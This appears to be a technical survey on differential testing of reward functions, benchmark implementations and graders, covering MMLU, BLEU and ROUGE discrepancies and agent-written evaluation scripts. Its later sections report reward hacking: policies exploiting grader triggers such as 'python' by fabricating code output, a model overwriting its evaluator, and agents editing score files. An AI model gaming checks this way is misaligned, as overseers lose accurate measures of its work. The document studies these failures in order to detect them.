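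According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these distances are particularly suitable when the true rewards are available. In differential testing, the true rewards aren't available, so a distance only measures how far apart two functions are. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by distance and treating larger groups as more likely to be correct. This is majority voting again, and it fails if the rewards share a mistake.

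### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions as Python programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 methods of automatic reward design, including two early ones based on language models, Eureka and Text2Reward. Eureka gives a language model a task description and the environment's source code, and has it write a batch of reward functions. It trains a policy on each, keeps the function whose policy scores best, and has the model improve it. Text2Reward gives the model a simplified description of the environment instead of the source code. It sends error messages back to the model until the code runs, and a person can suggest changes after watching the trained robot.

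In one run of Eureka, the model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that has to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the policy trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Eureka measured these success rates by training eight policies for a million steps each. Comparing the programs on a few hundred recorded transitions would take seconds and might show why the worst one failed.

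There doesn't seem to be a published study that runs separately written reward programs for the same task on the same transitions and investigates where their outputs differ. A method called CARD comes close. It keeps recordings of successful and failed attempts from earlier rounds, checks whether a new reward function scores the successes higher, and skips training if it doesn't. Because the outcomes of the recorded attempts are already known, this check needs no second program, but it misses any fault that still leaves the successes scoring above the failures.

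The other practice is to measure the EPIC distance between generated reward functions and a reference function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses the reward function supplied with each environment as the reference, and the language model doesn't see it. On ten robot-arm tasks, the best function from each round was on average about 0.2 away from the supplied one for three of the four methods tested, including Eureka and CARD, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random functions were 0.65 away. Further rounds of improvement didn't reduce the distance, and a smaller distance wasn't associated with a higher benchmark score.

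The distance may still be useful for finding bugs. The study measured only the winner of each round, which excluded most functions with serious faults. It also took its transitions from a competent policy, and Mirage shows that such a sample can miss faults in states that a good policy avoids.

The supplied function isn't always a good reference either. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot must walk or crawl, nine trained policies earned at least 75% of the available reward, but the two people who rated the videos found all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies, one that hops backwards and one that rocks in place, earned a comparable amount. A generated function that agreed perfectly with the supplied one would reward the same behaviour.

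A second reward function can expose such a fault if it measures something different. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the supplied reward but poorly on one representing the patient's preferences. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The difference between the two scores would have been a reason to check the recording.

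### What to compare

The most direct test compares how two programs rank whole trajectories. The tester records a range of trajectories, computes each one's return with both programs, and looks for pairs that the programs rank differently. Fifty trajectories give 1,225 pairs. Ties aside, one program must be wrong about each pair they rank differently, and a person can usually tell which by watching both recordings.

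In the corridor, A and B rank the direct route first, the route with a wait second, and the route that doubles back third. C reverses the order of all three pairs. The recordings should start in the same state, because shaping would otherwise add different amounts to their returns.

Comparing rankings can show that two programs differ, but not which line of code causes the difference. Most reward functions written by language models are weighted sums of terms, such as one for reaching an object and one for pressing it, so a tester can also check each term separately. Moving the gripper a centimetre further from the button should never raise the term for reaching it. This is a metamorphic test, so it works even if both programs have the same sign error. Shaping terms must be handled separately because they can be negative on a good step, as when B gives −4 for reaching the goal.

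When a program adds terms together, changing the units of one term can change which attempt scores higher, while multiplying every term by 100 can't. Suppose a program penalizes each attempt by its distance to the target, summed over the attempt, plus 0.01 times the effort. A forceful attempt with a total distance of 2 metres and an effort of 100 scores −3, and a gentle attempt with 2.5 metres and an effort of 20 scores higher, at −2.7. If a second program measures distance in centimetres but keeps the same weight for effort, the scores are −201 and −250.2, so the forceful attempt scores higher. The tester should include attempts that are better on one term and worse on another, because programs with different units may still agree when one attempt is better on every term.

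The end of an episode needs its own test cases. If a time limit stops the agent in state 1, the return is 0 under reward A but 4.5 under B, five times the return for reaching the goal. A policy trained on B could then score higher by running out of time than by finishing. Setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends fixes this.

A constant bonus can cause a similar problem. Suppose a program adds 1 to every reward in A, as a bonus for staying active. Going straight to the goal now returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and ends the episode, while waiting forever returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. EPIC would report a distance of zero, because its theory assumes that episodes never end, and in that case adding a constant doesn't change how policies rank. Comparing complete episodes of different lengths would expose the bonus.

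When a programmer reorganises code without meaning to change its behaviour, the old and new versions should return the same numbers, apart from rounding, so any other difference is a bug. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues, describes a case in which comparing the two versions would have helped. They were training a language model with rewards based on human preferences, and a reorganisation of the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and training still kept the text close to natural language. The model learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could.

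Running the old and new reward code on two sentences, one pleasant and one unpleasant, would have shown the reversal before training began. It would also have shown which version was wrong, since the researchers knew which sentence should score higher.

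## Reimplementing a whole evaluation

Reward code and test suites are only parts of an evaluation. If two teams each build a complete evaluation, they may report scores of 71% and 64% for the same model on the same benchmark, and the scores alone don't show which part of the code caused the gap.

### Finding the stage that differs

An evaluation usually has six stages: it builds a prompt from each question, samples a response from the model, runs any tools the model calls, extracts an answer, scores it, and combines the scores into one number. Rerunning the first three stages usually produces different responses. The last three can run on saved responses, and they give the same result each time unless the scorer is a language model.

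The tester should therefore begin by saving both teams' responses and running both scorers (here meaning the last three stages) on each set. Suppose the results are:

| | Team A's scorer | Team B's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's responses | 71% | 70% |
| Team B's responses | 65% | 64% |

Changing the scorer moves the result by one point and changing the responses moves it by six, so most of the gap comes from the prompt, the sampling settings or the tools. The tester now keeps one scorer and copies these three from one version to the other, one at a time, until the gap closes.

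If each scorer instead gives about 70% on its own team's responses and about 10% on the other team's, the cause is probably answer extraction, because each scorer parses only the answer format specified in its own team's prompt. Both evaluations work, but one team's scorer can't be paired with the other team's prompt.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applied several scorers to 2,160 saved episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's own scorer compares the final database with the correct one, while a judge model reads the conversation. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scorer on only 56.2% of episodes. Since both graded the same episodes, neither the agent's prompt nor its sampling can explain the disagreement.

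In 11 episodes, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it, for instance by cancelling a booking that the customer wasn't entitled to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a database change and whether one had happened. This was expected, since the rule tests for exactly this failure and takes the right answer from the benchmark's key. The result still shows that a fluent conversation can hide from one scorer an error that another detects easily.

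Equal totals can hide differences too, so a tester should also compare results task by task. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* recommends this to AI agents that port benchmarks to Harbor, a common framework for running them. The agent lists the tasks solved only in the original and those solved only in the port. If the lists have 12 and 11 tasks, chance is a likely explanation, but if they have 20 and 3, the port probably makes some tasks harder. Another sign of a fault is a task that always fails in the port but sometimes succeeds in the original.

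### The three versions of MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, covering 57 subjects. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated by running three implementations of MMLU on the same models.

The test's original implementation, from Berkeley, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's version, part of the HELM suite, has the model generate text and checks whether it produces the right letter. The leaderboard used a third version, from EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which compares the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and its text.

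| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B lost almost 15 points under the Harness, and Falcon-40B rose from third place to first. GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored close to random guessing under the original, gained 7 points, so no constant correction could convert one set of scores into another.

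The scoring rule can't explain all of the smaller differences between HELM and the original, because HELM scored Falcon-40B 1.3 points higher. If the right letter is the most probable of all possible next tokens, it must also be the most probable of the four letters. So with identical prompts, and if HELM always takes the most probable token, every answer marked correct in HELM would also be marked correct in the original. The prompts are an obvious candidate for the other cause, because HELM adds the word "Question:" and an extra space.

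Most of this difference came from an undocumented choice among three reasonable scoring rules, since the label "MMLU" didn't indicate which one produced a score. A bug may also have contributed, since users reported that the Harness encoded prompts and answers in a way that disadvantaged only the LLaMA models. The developers changed the Harness to match the original, and Hugging Face staff re-ran the leaderboard. The published scores don't separate the effect of the bug from that of the scoring rule, which would have required changing one at a time.

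Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) later introduced a leaderboard that uses standardised prompts and publishes every raw prompt and prediction. Anyone who doubts a score can run another scorer on the same predictions.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. The score depends on how the software splits text into words. For example, "rich text" in the translation matches "rich-text" in the reference only if the software splits the hyphenated word in two.

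*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored one system's translations in 12 language directions after processing them and their references in several common ways. The scores for a single direction differed by up to 1.8 points, and by about 1 on average, which is more than many papers claim as an improvement. From German to English, the official script of the annual WMT translation conference gave 33.0 and a popular alternative gave 31.2, but from English to Russian the official script gave the lower score, 32.0 against 33.3.

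These gaps came from choices that papers rarely reported. Post couldn't determine the settings behind four of seven well-known papers. Even the test data were ambiguous, because WMT's 2014 English–German test set exists in versions with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. An unreported choice can also be a mistake. Post admits that an early workflow processed the references by accident, which changed scores by half a point. To fix this, Post wrote SacreBLEU, which downloads the references itself so that users can't alter them, and prints a line recording every setting.

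Packages that compute ROUGE, a similar measure for summaries, also had plain bugs. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) ran 17 of them on about 13,000 summaries and compared each score with that of the original program, ROUGE-1.5.5. Only one package had no scoring errors, and its distributor also shipped a faulty one under the same name. One widely used package, developed at Microsoft, gave recall more weight than precision because a programmer had confused two settings of the original program, a mistake that only a comparison with different software could expose. In Grusky's test, this weighting added 1.21 points to the score.

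Another package scored every summary correctly but added random noise when it combined the scores. A tester who compared only the individual scores would have missed the noise, which is a good reason to test aggregation separately by giving both versions the same list of scores.

Grusky separated the effect of these bugs from that of settings by running ROUGE-1.5.5 itself in ten configurations. Treating "jump" and "jumping" as the same word raised one score by 1.68 points, and failing to split summaries into sentences lowered another by 11.17. The five best models at the time differed by only about half a point on average. Grusky also chose a faulty package and favourable settings to raise the score of a trivial method, which copies an article's first three sentences, from 40.34 to 73.89, compared with 47.78 for the best real model.

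Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used faulty packages, but the estimate assumes that papers that don't name their software used faulty packages as often as those that do. As with any reference implementation, the comparison also can't reveal bugs in ROUGE-1.5.5 itself.

### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

Newer evaluations have more settings that can differ. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares how four software libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each library has its own prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

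Epoch found that this six-point difference wasn't statistically significant, and that repeated runs of a single implementation vary about as much. The difference is only 12 questions. With a true accuracy near 77%, chance alone can give a single run a standard error of up to 3 points.

The scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, has a much larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A model can fix more bugs with a better file editor, so each score is a correct measurement of a different combination of model and scaffold. A standard scaffold is better for comparing models, while a company's own scaffold gives a better idea of what its model can achieve.

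Open models can also score differently depending on which company hosts them. Citing Epoch's chart, the technology news site The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Many of these differences come from faults. Some hosts cut responses short or returned nothing, and one ignored the requested level of reasoning. Others refused requests because of rate limits, and Epoch counted any request that still failed after retries as a wrong answer. It did this to test the hosts, and normally clears such errors before publishing a model's score. A team that reimplements a benchmark and unknowingly counts these failures as wrong answers will underestimate the model.

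Missing results affect aggregation too. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 330 of those 477 scores 69.2%, or 66.0% if the missing 23 count as failures. Companies also change how they combine repeated attempts. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, notes that OpenAI went from 64 attempts to 8 when taking a majority vote on AIME problems. Changing the number of attempts in a vote can change what the score measures, whereas averaging over more attempts makes a score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

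A difference between two evaluations is an error only if the specification determines the setting that caused it, or if either evaluation doesn't do what its developers intended. Otherwise the two teams have measured different things, and each needs to report its settings.

Because scores vary by chance, comparing two versions requires a rule for deciding when they match. Harbor requires their score ranges to overlap. If three runs of the original give 44%, 46% and 48%, and three runs of the port give 47%, 49% and 51%, the two match. This rule is easy to apply but crude. Even a perfect port has a 10% chance of failing with three runs per side, because 2 of the 20 equally likely orderings put all of one side's scores above the other's. With two runs per side, the chance is 33%. Adding runs also widens both ranges, so a faulty port becomes more likely to pass, even though more data should make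 the fault easier to detect. Comparing average scores in a way that accounts for their uncertainty avoids this problem.

### Evaluation scripts written by AI agents

AI agents now write evaluations. In *A2Eval* (2026), one agent writes the code that runs the model being tested, and another writes the scoring code. The second agent sees the model's responses while it works, so its code may handle the formats in those responses but fail on others.

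*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often such code fails. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote evaluation code for 20 existing agents, with one vague and one specific set of requirements for each. A script succeeded if it ran the first time and produced meaningful results, which ruled out scripts that gave every response the same score, used invented data, or treated the agent's own answers as the answer key.

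| How the model worked | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 15% | 17.5% |
| Coding assistant, agent's source code only | 45% | 60% |
| Coding assistant, plus recordings of the agent | 17.5% | 35% |
| The same, writing a plan first | 32.5% | 30% |
| EvalAgent, the researchers' own tool | 62.5% | 65% |

Recordings made the scripts more relevant but harder to write, because the code had to parse the recordings. Writing a plan first led to more error-handling code, which often prevented a crash but left every score at zero. EvalAgent supplies instructions, reusable code and current documentation for software libraries. Without the documentation, Sonnet's success rate with EvalAgent fell from 65% to 20%.

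These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. Many of the failures also had simple causes. Nine of Sonnet's 14 failures with EvalAgent came from the same missing function, which one library required, and fixing this would have raised the success rate to an estimated 87.5%.

The two models mostly failed in different ways. This seems promising for differential testing, but the failures counted were crashes, which are obvious without a second script. The dangerous scripts run without crashing and return plausible but wrong scores. The study doesn't count these, though it describes some. One script scored travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so a note that a museum was closed earned as much as a detailed plan for visiting it. Another project's plan called for expert review on a five-point scale, but the code only checked for keywords.

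A second script, written from the same specification, could expose such shortcuts, but published trials of this seem to be rare, if there are any. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) comes fairly close. It tests auditing agents on research reports that contain deliberately inserted errors, but the auditors inspect the existing work and don't write their own version. The coding experiments described earlier are therefore the best available guide to how well rewriting works for agent-written evaluations.

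Rewriting also requires materials that are often missing. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tried to audit 188 repositories produced by research agents but excluded 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable and another 10 because they had no source code.

The second agent shouldn't see the first script or the published score, or it may adjust its code until the numbers match. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) applies a similar rule to research tasks, giving no credit for an "independent replication" if the agent had already read the result in the source paper.

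### What two versions can share

Two independently written evaluations normally load the same answer key, so comparing them won't reveal any wrong answers in it.

Reimplementation also can't show whether a metric measures the intended ability. Two correct BLEU programs will give the same score to a translation that matches many phrases in the reference but reverses its meaning. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports a similar problem with programs that label agents' behaviour. Their labels could be correct under the programs' own rules but misleading about what the agent did, and a faithful reimplementation would assign the same labels.

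The environment is another common weakness. If an agent can read the expected outputs or edit the file that records its score, it can get full marks without doing the task. A second version of the evaluation that runs in the same environment will give it full marks too. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley published an audit of agent benchmarks highlighting this problem. Epoch warns that agents with web access may also find the original dataset online, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

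### Controls with known scores

A control is a submission whose correct score the tester knows beforehand, so it can expose even a fault that both versions share. The simplest controls are an empty submission and a correct solution.

An empty submission should usually score zero. If it doesn't, the scorer may be reading an answer that isn't there. For example, a program that takes the first capital letter from A to D will read "Answer:" as a choice of A, which is right about a quarter of the time. In some evaluations, though, a nonzero score is expected. A customer-service agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, which is the correct final state whenever the policy requires a refusal, so a scorer that checks only the database will pass it. The tester should count the tasks this affects before interpreting any scores.

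Harbor requires a correct solution to pass every task before anyone compares models. If the solution fails, running it in the original benchmark shows whether the solution or the port is at fault. This control also helps with tasks that no model has solved. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a collection of difficult tasks, points out that a pass rate of zero is ambiguous. If a known solution passes, the task is at least possible.

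These two controls together aren't enough, since a scorer that accepts anything except an empty response would give the expected result on both. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents program the rules of games, therefore also requires a naive solution to fail. Its checks also include a random submission, a set of deliberately broken solutions, and an independent recalculation of important quantities. The naive solution is probably the most useful check, because it resembles what a weak model would submit.

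Intermediate scores also need a control. A tester can save 100 responses and mark them by hand. If 37 are correct, both versions should report 37%. A program that drops unparseable responses from the total, or counts them twice, will report a different score even if it handles the empty submission and the correct solution properly.

The answers in a control must come from somewhere other than the benchmark's key, because the key will score 100% against itself no matter how many of its answers are wrong. A person who solves 50 of the questions independently may find some of the wrong answers.

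Controls bypass the model, so they test only the environment and the last three stages. If both versions give the expected score on every control but their scores for a real model differ by more than the variation between repeated runs, the tester should next compare the prompts, sampling settings and tools.

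## Comparing graders while a model trains against one

A comparison made before training measures how two graders differ on the outputs of an untrained policy. Training then moves the policy's outputs towards whatever the reward function accepts, so a grading error that was rare in the comparison can become common.

Suppose a grader accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, and the untrained policy writes the phrase once in 1,000 responses. There is a 61% chance that a comparison on 500 responses will not include the phrase. In a training run that scores 256 responses per step, the phrase will appear about once every four steps at first, and the grader will reward it each time. If each step raises the odds of the phrase by 5%, half of the policy's responses will contain it after about 140 steps.

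### The signal factor J

The simplest theory of how a grader's errors affect training uses one number:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

J is the probability that a correct response earns a reward (1 minus the false-negative rate) minus the probability that a wrong response does (the false-positive rate). It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often. On the MATH-500 figures given earlier, J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

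Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J implies for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average weight of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. If p is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate

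dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and a lower J mostly slows the fall. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. When p is exactly 1, nothing changes, because the policy never produces a correct response that could be rewarded.

To test this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and reversed the grader's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

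| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time. The two runs at J = 0.3 ended at different accuracies, and σ may explain why. When most responses are wrong, false positives make the rewards vary more, which increases σ and weakens each update. If the base model's accuracy were 12.8% on every prompt, σ would start at 0.44 in the run with false positives and 0.19 in the run with false negatives.

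The claim that noise changes only the speed of learning is less well supported. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know where the accuracies would have settled. Their theory also predicts that J affects the final accuracy if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it often does.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real graders make systematic errors, which depend on what a response contains. For example, a checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 does so every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared systematic errors with random ones. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can compute, and added one kind of error at a time to a correct grader. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after 500 training steps.

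| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
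| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The random errors did limited damage, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false negatives did almost no damage because the models learned to avoid the marker. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused language-detection errors.

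With "Certainly", the policies added the word to otherwise normal working. Every response then earned the full reward, so nothing pushed the policies to improve further. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. In one example, the policy gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637.

J doesn't predict this collapse. The "python" grader accepts every correct answer, so its J can't fall below zero. Suppose a policy works by hand in 90% of its responses, getting half of those right, and pretends to run Python in the other 10%, getting all of those wrong. The grader accepts 10 of every 55 wrong responses, so J is 0.82, which predicts learning. But working by hand earns an average reward of 0.5 and pretending to run Python earns 1, so training favours pretending, and accuracy falls from 45% towards zero. The prediction fails because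 the theory assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong response.

Egashira and colleagues use a measure called conditional advantage to predict which triggers are dangerous. They take the responses that contain a trigger and average the training weights that a correct grader would give them. The result is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They then trained OLMo with graders that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase, including these four:

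| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase that accompanies good reasoning causes a plateau. A phrase that accompanies bad reasoning causes a collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to disappear if it is rare. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was less common, and the policy learned to solve the problems before it learned to exploit the phrase.

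This gives a better way to rank the disagreements found before training than counting them. Once a tester has traced a group of disagreements to a single trigger, they can check how often the policy produces it and whether the responses containing it are unusually bad. Error rates alone can be misleading. When the researchers made a grader accept near-misses on only one side of the correct value, halving the range it accepted, its false-positive rate before training fell, but the policies trained against it were worse.

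The danger also depends on the policy and on how reliably the trigger works. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the base model had no effect on it. When the grader accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word, probably because honest working eventually earned more reward.

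### When weak tests did little harm

These researchers planted the errors themselves, so it was unclear whether the ordinary faults of a test suite would do the same damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. In one set of runs, Zhang rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for passing the original tests, about three per task. The other set used about a hundred additional tests per task instead. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, 400 steps and five random seeds.

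The runs with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward. Zhang scored both sets of models with the additional tests on 292 held-out tasks, and the models trained on the stronger tests led by only 0.20 points. The 95% upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had chosen in advance.

The false positives also didn't become more common during training. Among the programs that the weak tests rewarded, 14.5% failed the additional tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Zhang then ran two other small models for 800 steps with three seeds each and again found no increase. The evidence is good for one, a DeepSeek model, but weaker for the other, a Llama model, because the statistical test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

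Failing the additional tests doesn't always mean that a program is wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that were rewarded but failed these tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Others failed because of a faulty test, an input outside the task's contract or a time limit.

The held-out result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. A larger model or a longer run might give a different result.

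### Why the two results differ

The most plausible explanation is that the "python" trick works on every problem, whereas a faulty test suite accepts only certain wrong programs for one task. A policy that learns one of those programs gains nothing on the next task. Zhang found that untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and that training mostly kept rewarding those kinds and did not produce new ones. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed, they earned the same reward, as in Ray's small optimisation tests, so the reward did not favour the wrong one.

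Training can collapse even when the grader is code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it, which works on any task. The model eventually did this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. They also describe a collapse with a judge model whose weakness nobody had planted. The judge tended to approve generic openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

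When a disagreement reveals a false positive, the tester should ask whether the same trick would work on other prompts. If it would, the false positive is worth fixing before training, even if it is very rare. A false positive that depends on one task's tests is less urgent, though it still inflates the reported reward.

### The running check

Some exploits appear only after training has begun, so the comparison has to continue during the run. At regular intervals, the tester samples the policy's current outputs and scores them with a monitoring grader, whose verdicts don't affect the reward. The tester then plots the gap between the acceptance rates of the monitoring grader and the training grader.

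It helps to plot each direction of disagreement separately. Here is a made-up example:

| Training step | Only the reward grader accepts | Only the monitoring grader accepts | Gap | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 0 points | 8% |
| 100 | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 8% |
| 200 | 13% | 1% | 12 points | 14% |

At step 100, the disagreement rate is still 8%, but the policy has moved towards outputs that only the reward grader accepts. With 1,000 responses per check, a rate of 4% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a change of a few points would be visible in this plot.

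Zhang's comparison was a check of this kind. The gap between the graders stayed steady, which showed that the weak tests were overstating performance but that the policy wasn't learning to exploit them further. A growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the grader it trains against. It could also mean that the policy has adopted a format that the monitoring grader can't parse, so someone should read a few of the new disagreements before stopping the run.

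The checks have to be frequent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the grader that accepts near-misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. In another study, which Gupta and Joshi review, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in a judge. A check every ten steps would have caught all of these early, but a check every hundred could have come too late.

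*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows such a gap opening. Each task describes some trains and labels the ones that go east. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual grader applies the rule to the listed trains and checks the resulting directions, so it also accepts a response that just lists the eastbound trains by name.

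The monitoring grader applies the same response to a copy of the task with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still works because red cars are still red, but a list of the old names fails. This is a metamorphic test, and its writer had to recognize that the correct verdict shouldn't depend on names.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained against the usual grader scored about the same on that grader and on the renamed tasks until around step 250. After that, its reward kept rising while its score on the renamed tasks levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10, but a comparison that stopped at step 200 would have shown almost no gap.

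Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano gave 184 responses that passed only the usual check. OLMo 3 32B gave none at any difficulty, while OLMo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, gave 13 in 1,000 tasks. These results all come from one family of logic puzzles, and the training result comes from a single small model.

A monitoring grader can also measure false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues send about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model during training. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 responses and the model checks 60 of the 600 rejections. If it finds 6 correct, about 60 of the 600 are probably correct. The false-negative rate is then about 60/460, or 13%, assuming the 400 acceptances were right. Six is a small count, so the estimate should combine several batches.

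Cai and colleagues use the estimated rate to correct the training update. With a checker that rejected certain formats, the corrected run scored 31.2 and the uncorrected run scored 20.4. With real graders, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. But sampling only rejections misses false positives, so this check would never detect the "python" trick.

### Putting both graders into the reward

If a monitoring grader can detect these errors, its verdicts could also be used as a reward. Researchers first studied this with ensembles of reward models trained on human preferences. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rewarded a policy with either the lowest score from several reward models or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both worked better than a single reward model. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original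 policy prevented overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the outputs falls.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They also found that ensembles helped, especially when the members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some exploits survived because every reward model in the ensemble made the same error.

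For graders that only accept or reject, taking the minimum means both must accept a response. Suppose each grader accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J is 0.70. If their errors are independent, the combined grader accepts 4% of wrong responses and rejects 19% of correct ones, and J rises to 0.77. If they accept exactly the same wrong responses but reject correct ones independently, the combined grader still accepts 20% of wrong responses, and J falls to 0.61, making the reward worse than with one grader.

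When the reward is the minimum of two graders' scores, training concentrates on the errors that both graders accept. Suppose 4% of the untrained policy's responses are wrong but accepted only by grader A, another 4% are wrong but accepted only by grader B, and 0.5% are wrong but accepted by both. Of these, only the last kind is rewarded. As the policy produces more of them, the graders disagree less often, which looks like an improvement even though the policy is getting worse.

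Two graders that share no errors before training can come to share some as the policy changes. Suppose A accepts any response containing "Certainly" and B accepts any response containing "Thought Process:". If no response in the original sample contains both phrases, the tester will find no common failures, but the policy can still learn to write both. Averaging the verdicts could make that easier, because either phrase alone gets half the reward. Taking the minimum gives a response with only one of the phrases no reward unless the other grader also accepts it.

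Egashira and colleagues saw a policy satisfy two graders in a similar way when they used the faulty grader on most training steps and a correct one on the rest. Using the correct grader every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every other step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This outcome was good because one grader was correct, but if both had been faulty, the policy could have combined two tricks.

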